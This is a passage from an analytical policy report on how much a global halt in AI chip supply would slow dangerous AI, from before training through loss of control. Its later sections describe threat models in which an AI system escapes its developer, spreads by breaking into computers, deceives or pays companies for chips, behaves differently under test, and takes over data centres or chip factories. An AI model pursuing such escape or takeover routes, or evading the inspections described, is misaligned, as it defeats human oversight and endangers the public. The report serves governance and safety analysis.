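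Another part of the objection is that some improvements help only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small language model, one at a time and then together, to measure each one's contribution. Most saved less than half the computation. They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a higher one.

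Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolate to training runs of about 10²² operations. The long-run trend among notable models had reached that size by 2023, though GPT-4's run was far larger. At 10²² operations, they estimate a 3,360-fold total gain since 2012. They attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose value grows with the size of the run: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. For small runs, they could find less than a 100-fold gain over the same period. They conclude that limits on computing, including those in the chip supply chain, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

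That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not mean that a halt would remove 88% of software progress. A new design that works best in large runs would still help at today's size, which is already very large. A halt would remove only the extra benefit of using existing designs in ever larger runs. Even that loss would be delayed, because installed chips allow runs perhaps 10 to 20 times larger than Grok 4's. The largest runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, so that growth could have continued for about one and a half to two years after Grok 4's release in 2025. Developers have probably used some of that room since then.

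The precise percentages also rest on limited evidence. Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments and extrapolated to training runs at least 10,000 times larger. They did not test improvements in training data, or the later stages of training that produce reasoning models.

### Can researchers substitute for chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace research computing. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how each company's ratio of chips to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

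The answer depends on how easily labour can replace chips, which the elasticity of substitution measures. If it is above 1, more labour can largely make up for a shortage of chips, and if it is 0, extra labour is useless without more chips to match. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58 when they counted raw computing, but at −0.10, effectively 0, when they counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models.

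These two results have very different implications for a halt. Suppose AI multiplied research labour 100-fold while the number of chips stayed the same, and that labour and chips started out equally important. Research effort would rise about 35-fold with an elasticity of 2.58 and not at all with an elasticity of 0.

Neither estimate is solid. For the second, Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, which is the quantity whose effect they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

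There are several replies to the idea that a shortage of chips would hold software back:

- Better researchers can choose and design experiments more carefully, so they need fewer of them. AI researchers might be especially good at this.
- Much of the recent progress may come from better training data, which could depend less on the size of the run. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training computing.
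- Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that under a long shortage they would look for algorithms that suit smaller runs, as university researchers already do.

The last reply seems plausible over several years, but it gives little reason to expect the same pace in the first year of a halt. The 700-fold gain for GPT-2 also gives it some support, since GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. An Epoch AI author is more sceptical, asking why nobody has already found such improvements if they are easy to find. The author expects compute bottlenecks to be strong, but not strong enough to rule out a rapid acceleration.

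### Could AI research speed itself up on fixed chips?

A halt would matter much less if AI systems could improve their own software fast enough to make up for the missing chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if such an explosion is possible, hardware limits would not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. But whether one is possible on fixed hardware is disputed. A newer model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), can't settle the question because it explicitly leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiments.

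Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could accelerate with no growth in chips or human staff. In their model, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research, which produces better software. If this loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips; otherwise, it slows over time.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each tripling of software efficiency adds about seven points. They assume that efficiency and research effort have recently grown at the same rate, so a seven-point gain must triple research effort to keep progress at the same pace, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

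Their estimate of the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding tools gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity:

*4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point*

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They cite a survey in which technical workers reported 1.4- to 2-fold gains, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. On this evidence, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

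However, the 15% threshold is based on software progress of threefold a year. With the same growth in research effort, sixfold progress would lower the threshold to about 9%, the same as the estimate, and tenfold progress would lower it to about 7%. But research effort may now be growing faster than in the model, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

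Tests of AI agents give another reason to doubt a rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human researchers kept finding improvements, spending about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

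AI may also improve only some parts of the process. If two steps each take half the computing and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles. Progress then stalls until somebody improves the other step. Software progress could therefore surge during a halt and then slow down.

In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two co-authors say that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The loop in which AI helps improve AI is also getting stronger as AI becomes more useful in research, so a later halt would be more likely to begin after the loop can sustain itself.

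### Getting more out of each chip

Gains from engineering are easier to bound. Dean assumes 40% utilisation, so perfect utilisation would raise output 2.5-fold. H100e figures already assume 8-bit numbers, so moving to 4 bits would at most roughly double output again, and only on chips built for it, such as Blackwell.

Together, these changes could raise output at most fivefold, and real training runs would fall well short of that. A fivefold gain equals less than 18 months of software progress at a rate of threefold a year. The gain would add to that progress, because the usual estimates of software progress count operations and leave out how quickly a chip performs them.

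Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an early language model, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Because of its smaller size, DistilBERT produces about 1.7 times as much output as BERT with the same number of operations.

Distillation does more to spread existing abilities than to create new ones, because somebody first has to train the larger model. During a halt, it would let an AI system run more copies of a slightly weaker version of itself. MIRI's catch-up estimate already includes some of this effect, so adding distillation separately would count that part twice.

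### Moving chips from other work

At the end of 2025, the five leading AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing. The rest could in principle move to frontier AI without any new chips. The table shows the largest possible gain, with every installed chip used for frontier AI, for both estimates of the installed base.

| Who receives the chips | Use at the end of 2025 | Gain with 16 million H100e installed | Gain with 12 million H100e installed |
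|---|---|---|---|
| The five developers together | 6.1 million H100e | 2.6× | 2.0× |
| OpenAI alone | 1.7 million H100e | 9× | 7× |

For the five developers together, even the larger gain equals about ten months of software progress at threefold a year. A single developer could grow much more. OpenAI's computing capacity has been growing about fourfold a year, and taking over every chip in the world would let it keep up that pace for about 19 months. It could also move its own chips from serving customers to research. In 2025 it split its computing about evenly between the two, so doing both would increase its research computing about 18-fold.

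A developer could not get close to these limits by ordinary means, because it would have to outbid or displace every other user, including rival developers and the systems that select what people see on Google and Meta. But the leading developers' share was already growing even without a halt in chip supply. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's computing and grow a third faster than the world's stock end up with about 80% within five years.

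Because the extra chips would be spread over many sites, they would add more to the number of AI copies and experiments than to the size of a single training run. If a shortage of computing were holding back one company's research, the additional experiments could overcome that limit for a year or two, even while the world's total stock of chips stayed fixed.

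## At what stage of a loss of control would a halt matter?

A halt in chip supply would matter most before anyone had trained a dangerous system, because it could delay training by months or years. Once the system existed, the installed chips would be enough to run it, copy it and train a successor, so a halt then would change little in the first weeks of an emergency.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The table divides loss of control into four stages and gives an example of the hardware a system might use at each. The last column compares that hardware with the 39 million H100e that companies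 had sold by the end of September 2026, all of which would eventually have entered service even if sales had halted that day.

| Stage | Example of hardware | H100e | Share of 39 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has trained the system yet | A nine-month training run 20 times the size of Grok 4's | 520,000 | 1.3% |
| It runs only in its developer's data centres | OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 4% |
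| Copies run elsewhere | One server that can hold Kimi K2.6 | 8 | 0.00002% |
| It commands large fleets | The fleets of all five leading developers at the end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 16% |

None of these examples needs more than a sixth of the chips that a halt would leave.

### One, two and three years after a halt

If the stock would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, and no chips arrived or failed after the halt, the world would have this share of the chips it would have had:

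*share of the unhalted stock = 1 ÷ 2.5^(years since the halt)*

That is 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three.

A real halt would differ because some chips would arrive late, some would wear out, and software would improve. The next table gives a low and a high case for a halt at the start of October 2026, using the ranges from earlier sections.

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
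|---|---|---|
| What the halt stops | Sales | New wafers at foundries |
| Chips in service after late arrivals, before wear | 39 million H100e | 52 million H100e |
| Chips lost each year | 9% | 1% |
| Software gain each year | 1.4-fold | 3-fold |

In the results below, useful work is the number of H100e needed to do the same work with October 2026 software. In the columns without a halt, 31 million H100e are in service at the start, and software is assumed to keep improving threefold a year.

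| Time since the halt | Chips, no halt | Chips, halt | Useful work, no halt | Useful work, halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 78 million | 35 to 51 million | 230 million | 50 to 150 million |
| 2 years | 194 million | 32 to 51 million | 1.7 billion | 63 to 460 million |
| 3 years | 484 million | 29 to 50 million | 13 billion | 81 million to 1.4 billion |

After a three-year halt, the world would have between 6% and 10% of the chips it would otherwise have had. The range for useful work is wider, from 0.6% to 10%, mostly because nobody knows how well software research would go without new chips. Even in the low case, the installed chips would do 2.6 times as much work as on the first day of the halt. In the high case they would do 44 times as much, and the figure could be higher. If software improved tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses it does for training, each chip would do a thousand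 times as much work after three years.

The columns without a halt are also uncertain. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing quickly. Dean expects a shortage of wafers after 2027 to slow the yearly growth in the area of AI chips produced from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold. A halt achieves less if the stock would have grown more slowly without it. If the stock would only have doubled each year, a halt would leave it at 50%, 25% and 13% of the size it would otherwise have reached after one, two and three years.

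The date of the halt matters more than most of these assumptions. Companies had sold about 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025 and 39 million a year later, so a halt in 2025 would have left a stock less than half as large as a halt a year later. If wear removed 9% of the stock each year, it would take nine years to shrink from 39 million H100e to 16 million, and at 3% it would take 29 years.

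### Before anyone trains a dangerous system

A very large training run needs many chips in one place, and a halt would stop the largest sites from growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. Software is also improving threefold a year, so the effective size of the largest possible run grows about tenfold a year. Under a halt, only software improvements would increase it.

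Suppose a dangerous system needs a certain multiple of the effective compute that the largest site can provide on the day of the halt. The table shows how long developers would take to reach that multiple.

| Effective compute needed | No halt | Halt, software improves 3-fold a year | Halt, software improves 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times today's maximum | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
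| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 7 years |
| 100 times | 2 years | 4 years | 14 years |

A halt causes a longer delay when the dangerous system is further away. If the system needs only three times today's maximum, the halt delays it by six months to almost three years. Owners could shorten the delay by moving chips from smaller sites into a larger one, but they would need a building with enough power.

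If a dangerous system needs no more computation than the largest training run possible on chips already installed, a halt in chip supply would not delay it. Amazon's New Carlisle site could already perform 27 times as many operations in nine months as Grok 4's training needed. Developers may not have used all of this capacity yet, and a halt would not stop them from using the rest.

Nobody knows which of these cases applies. Scher and colleagues point out that AI researchers cannot reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities, and conclude that governments should set limits well below the level that looks dangerous. Their draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4. A site with 100,000 H100e can perform that many operations in three hours, so the treaty would rely on inspectors rather than a shortage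 of chips to enforce the limit.

If a government waits for clearer evidence of danger before it imposes a halt, that evidence might come too late. Somani and colleagues' report finds that the safety frameworks AI companies have published set no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The companies also do most of the testing themselves, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

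### While it runs only in its developer's data centres

A developer that noticed the problem could shut down its own machines, which would stop the system far sooner than a halt in chip supply. The halt would matter only if the developer didn't notice or didn't want to stop.

In that case, the halt would limit how many copies of the system could run and how many experiments they could do. OpenAI's computing capacity has been growing about fourfold a year, or 41% every three months. If the problem went unnoticed for a year and the halt had taken full effect before that year began, a developer that would otherwise have kept growing at that rate would end the year with a quarter of the capacity it would have had, unless it rented more of the existing chips.

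The system's share of the fleet could still grow quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. At that rate, usage would grow eightfold in three months, mostly by taking chips from other work. A halt would not prevent this growth until the agents had used up the capacity their developer was willing to give them.

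The installed chips could also support a lot of research before a halt took effect. A fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 could repeat a training run of GPT-4's size in four hours and one of Grok 4's size in four days. A halt on sales would take three to six months just to stop new chips from entering service. An AI system that could improve itself on the existing fleet might therefore finish several large training runs before the halt began to limit it.

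If the loop in which AI improves AI is still too weak to sustain itself, as the evidence so far suggests, a halt in chip supply would slow progress and could give the developer months or years to notice a problem. If the loop is strong enough to sustain itself, a halt might not slow progress much. Uncertainty about the loop's strength affects estimates of a halt's value at this stage more than uncertainty about the number of chips does.

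### Once copies run elsewhere

A halt in chip supply does very little once copies of the system run on machines its developer doesn't control. The 39 million H100e already sold are equivalent to almost 5 million servers large enough to hold Kimi K2.6.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an escaped system starts with 100 H100e, doubles its hardware every week and can reach at most 1% of the chips in service. It would reach that limit in about 12 weeks. A halt on sales that began on the day of the escape would make almost no difference in that time, because chips already sold would keep arriving at about the normal rate. Even a halt that stopped every delivery immediately would leave only about a fifth fewer chips in service by the end of the 12 weeks.

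*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a similar emergency. Groups of 10 to 16 people played senior national security officials advising the US president. In the first turn, they faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

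RAND ran the exercise four times with different participants. Many of them thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. They wanted a plan, written before the crisis, for identifying compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down. A halt in chip supply would do none of this, and during the week between the two turns it could have prevented at most a 1.8% increase in the world's stock of AI chips.

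RAND's exercise shows why a government might lose time before acting. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, so they first needed to know who was responsible. The exercise can't show how fast a real system would spread, because RAND's researchers decided that in advance.

In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer examines three last-resort measures against a rogue AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue system. Vermeer considers only measures with global reach that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice. All three are meant to act on existing machines or networks, as a response at this stage would need to.

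A halt could still help if the crisis lasted for years. It would stop the system from expanding onto new chips, and scarcity might make owners more likely to notice unexplained use of their machines. Both effects would be small in the first few months.

A system could also spread without escaping from its developer. Epoch AI finds that the best openly downloadable model has the cyber abilities that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If a closed model had dangerous cyber abilities, a model with similar abilities might be on many people's computers half a year later, and a halt at that point could not bring the copies back.

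### Once it commands large fleets or chip factories

At this stage the system would control a substantial share of the world's AI chips, whether through its developer, companies it had deceived or paid, or computers it had broken into. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

The system could then grow faster by taking over existing chips than by waiting for new ones. If it started with 6.1 million H100e and took over the rest of the 39 million, it would have 6.4 times as many chips. At its normal growth rate, the stock would take two years to increase that much. A supply halt would not prevent such a takeover, so people would have to defend the remaining data centres or shut them down.

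A halt would still limit what the system could do in the long run. As long as people controlled the factories, they could stop it from growing beyond the existing stock of chips. Those chips would also wear out, but too slowly for people to wait for them to fail.

If the system controlled a chip factory, an order to stop production would probably have no effect, so people would have to cut off the factory's power, materials or parts. Withholding high-bandwidth memory would work much faster than withholding new lithography machines.

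These measures would depend on people still controlling other parts of the supply chain. Very few firms make the most advanced lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory, so an AI system that controlled one factory would still need many others. It would be at a disadvantage in a long conflict over chip production, but it might not need new chips to do enormous damage.

### The case for a halt

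The case for a halt is strongest when governments impose it early. An early halt slows the largest training runs, and if somebody later creates a dangerous system, fewer chips are available to run it. If an AI system escaped in October 2028, after two years without new sales, 32 to 38 million H100e would be in service, depending on wear, compared with about 194 million without a halt.

A halt could affect AI agents more than these counts suggest, because newer chips are especially good at running agents. Agentic capacity recently grew 4.6-fold in one year, according to Epoch AI. If it kept growing at that rate without a halt, then two years into a halt it would be only about 5% of what it would otherwise have been, compared with 16% for ordinary computing capacity. If growth without a halt slowed to 3.3-fold a year, the figure for agentic capacity would be about 9%.

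A halt also gives governments time to find and control the existing chips. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days for countries to move all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored sites. At normal growth, the world's stock would increase by 35% in that time, so inspectors would have to track millions of new chips while looking for the old ones. Under a halt, the number they had to find would barely change once the last deliveries were installed.

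Scher and colleagues nevertheless prefer monitored production to a complete ban. They would stop production only at factories that inspectors could not track, and governments could also cap annual chip production at a level that allows for replacements and modest growth. They mention a complete ban as a fallback if monitoring or preventing smuggling proved infeasible. A ban would reduce the risk of chips going missing, but the world would lose whatever useful work the new chips could have done, and inspectors would still have to check that factories were not secretly making AI chips.

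### Objections to a halt

A halt works too slowly to help in an emergency, as the escape example shows, so a government that planned to wait until a system escaped would need other measures. This slowness is not a good objection to an early halt, which is meant to leave fewer chips available when an emergency begins.

Buyers might also hoard chips before the deadline. In the earlier example of a global halt with six months' notice, hoarding added only about one month of normal growth to the stock. Governments worried about hoarding should therefore worry even more about the length of the notice period.

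Hiding chips would be harder to deal with than buying them early. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips, and think voluntary declarations would not be enough to resolve those suspicions. A halt would make hidden chips more valuable because the owner's rivals could not buy new ones.

A halt might also lead to a surge when governments lifted it. Suppose they banned sales for two years but let factories keep making 8 million H100e a quarter, roughly the rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026. When the ban ended, 64 million H100e would be in warehouses. The installed stock could then rise from about 37 million to about 101 million as quickly as owners could install the chips. Developers would also have two years of software improvements to use on them.

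This surge would be dangerous, but it would not leave the world with more chips than if there had been no halt, since companies would have sold about 244 million H100e by then. If governments stopped the factories as well as sales, there would be no stockpile. After production restarted, the first new chips would take about seven months to reach service, and doubling the stock of 37 million would take about 14 more months at the old production rate. Governments could slow this further by capping annual production, as Scher and colleagues propose.

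A two-year delay would be of little use if nobody used the time. Scher and colleagues think that even a five-year pause in AI development might not be long enough to make superintelligence safe, though it could reduce the risk substantially. They would lift the restrictions only under conditions such as a record of several years of solving alignment problems, whereas a halt with a fixed end date would end without such a test.

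The last major objection is that some countries would not join a halt. China is the most important case, because it has its own factories and about a tenth of the world's computing capacity. In Dean's scenario, China keeps roughly a 12% share through 2027 and combines it into a single national project. If a halt excluded China, Huawei's expected 2026 output of 880,000 H100e would add only about 2% a year to the world's stock. But a training run of Grok 4's size needs just 26,000 H100e for nine months, so China would not need more computing capacity than the rest of the world to train a dangerous system.

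Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped AI development, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose denying chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, while letting members keep using and making chips under supervision. This gives countries a practical reason to join. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar bargain, in which members also get technical help with managing their AI systems.

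Taiwan makes most AI chips, but it probably could not sign such a treaty in the usual way because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

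A country could also join the treaty, build up its chip industry while a member, and then leave. The draft treaty requires a year's notice, during which the departing country would have to give up or permanently disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawal would be hard to prevent. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

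### Registering and moving the existing chips

Most of the weaknesses of a halt come from the chips it leaves running, so several proposals would restrict those chips too. Scher and colleagues would require countries to register every group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Owners could keep the chips but would have to house them at sites open to inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

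Each country would list the type, number and location of its chips and update the list at least every 90 days. It would have to announce transfers two weeks in advance and get approval for them. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, which would stop repair shops from secretly returning them to service.

The plan starts with the largest sites. The table compares the deadlines with the time each group of chips would need to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

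| Size of group | Time to reach the limit | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 H100e | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100e | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except at the largest sites, inspectors would find each group shortly before it could finish a banned run started on the first day. These deadlines come from an appendix that is more cautious than the treaty text, which requires even the smallest registered groups to be in monitored sites within 120 days.

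Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100e from their buildings and power use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to find small groups of chips through sales records, interviews, informers and undercover operations against smugglers.

The limit of 16 H100s would hinder training much more than it would hinder an escaped system. A server with eight H100s would not have to be registered, and it has room to run about 30 copies of Kimi K2.6 at once because the copies share one set of weights. Some larger models would exceed the memory limit. Kimi K3 needs 1,400 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, while 16 H100s have 1,280.

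Better software would also make any fixed limit less effective. If the operations needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, then after three years 16 H100s could do what had required about 430 at the start. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the limit to about 0.6 H100e, less than one chip. *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower its limits on computation as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues warn that limits would eventually have to cover ordinary consumer computers, and they propose restricting research into better algorithms instead. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research.

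### Switching chips off or slowing them down

If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, Scher and colleagues would require the owner to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This would reduce the working stock immediately, which a halt in supply cannot do. If governments switched off half of the 39 million H100e, the remaining 19.5 million would be about as many as companies had sold by the end of 2025. This would reverse about nine months of growth, provided that the owners complied.

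They also suggest limiting how fast chips can work or exchange data. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. An inspector could therefore replace a data centre's fast cables with slow ones, so that it could still run existing models but not train large new ones.

That distinction would help before anyone had trained a dangerous system, but slow cables would not stop an existing system from running. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much through inference alone. They expect inspections to become harder, or even impossible, as models improve. The rapid growth in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents is one reason to revisit the 2025 judgement.

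Leaving the chips in place also shortens the warning a government would get if another country broke the agreement. A country with New Carlisle's 700,000 H100e could do a run of Grok 4's size in ten days. If governments dismantled both the chips and the factories, Scher and colleagues think a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They still prefer monitoring because it would preserve the benefits of existing AI, but that preference depends on inspectors noticing violations and governments acting within days or weeks.

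### Chips whose licence expires

Another option is to build chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their licence to run. Scher and colleagues describe a version in which several countries would have to approve each renewal, so if one country left the agreement, the others could refuse to renew the licences for its chips. The researchers mention this as a way to make withdrawal harder, but do not include it in their draft treaty.

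If installed chips needed licences that expired, governments could shut them down by halting renewals. Suppose all 39 million H100e had one-year licences with renewal dates spread evenly over the year. If governments stopped renewing them, about 29 million would still work after three months, 20 million after six months and none after a year. Wear at 3% a year would remove only about 1 million over that year. Shorter licences would give governments faster control, but a missed renewal would interrupt ordinary work sooner.

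Existing chips do not have these locks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust controls on the chip would take two to five years to develop, although less secure versions might be ready in months. They hope that engineers could add controls to existing chips in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Owners who refused to install the controls or found a way around them could keep their chips running.

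A halt would also prevent new chips with locks from replacing old ones without them. Suppose every chip sold from October 2026 had an expiring licence, and governments halted sales a year later. The licensed chips would make up about 60% of a stock of 98 million H100e. By letting the licences expire, governments could shut down the chips sold that year, but the 39 million H100e sold before October 2026 would still be running.
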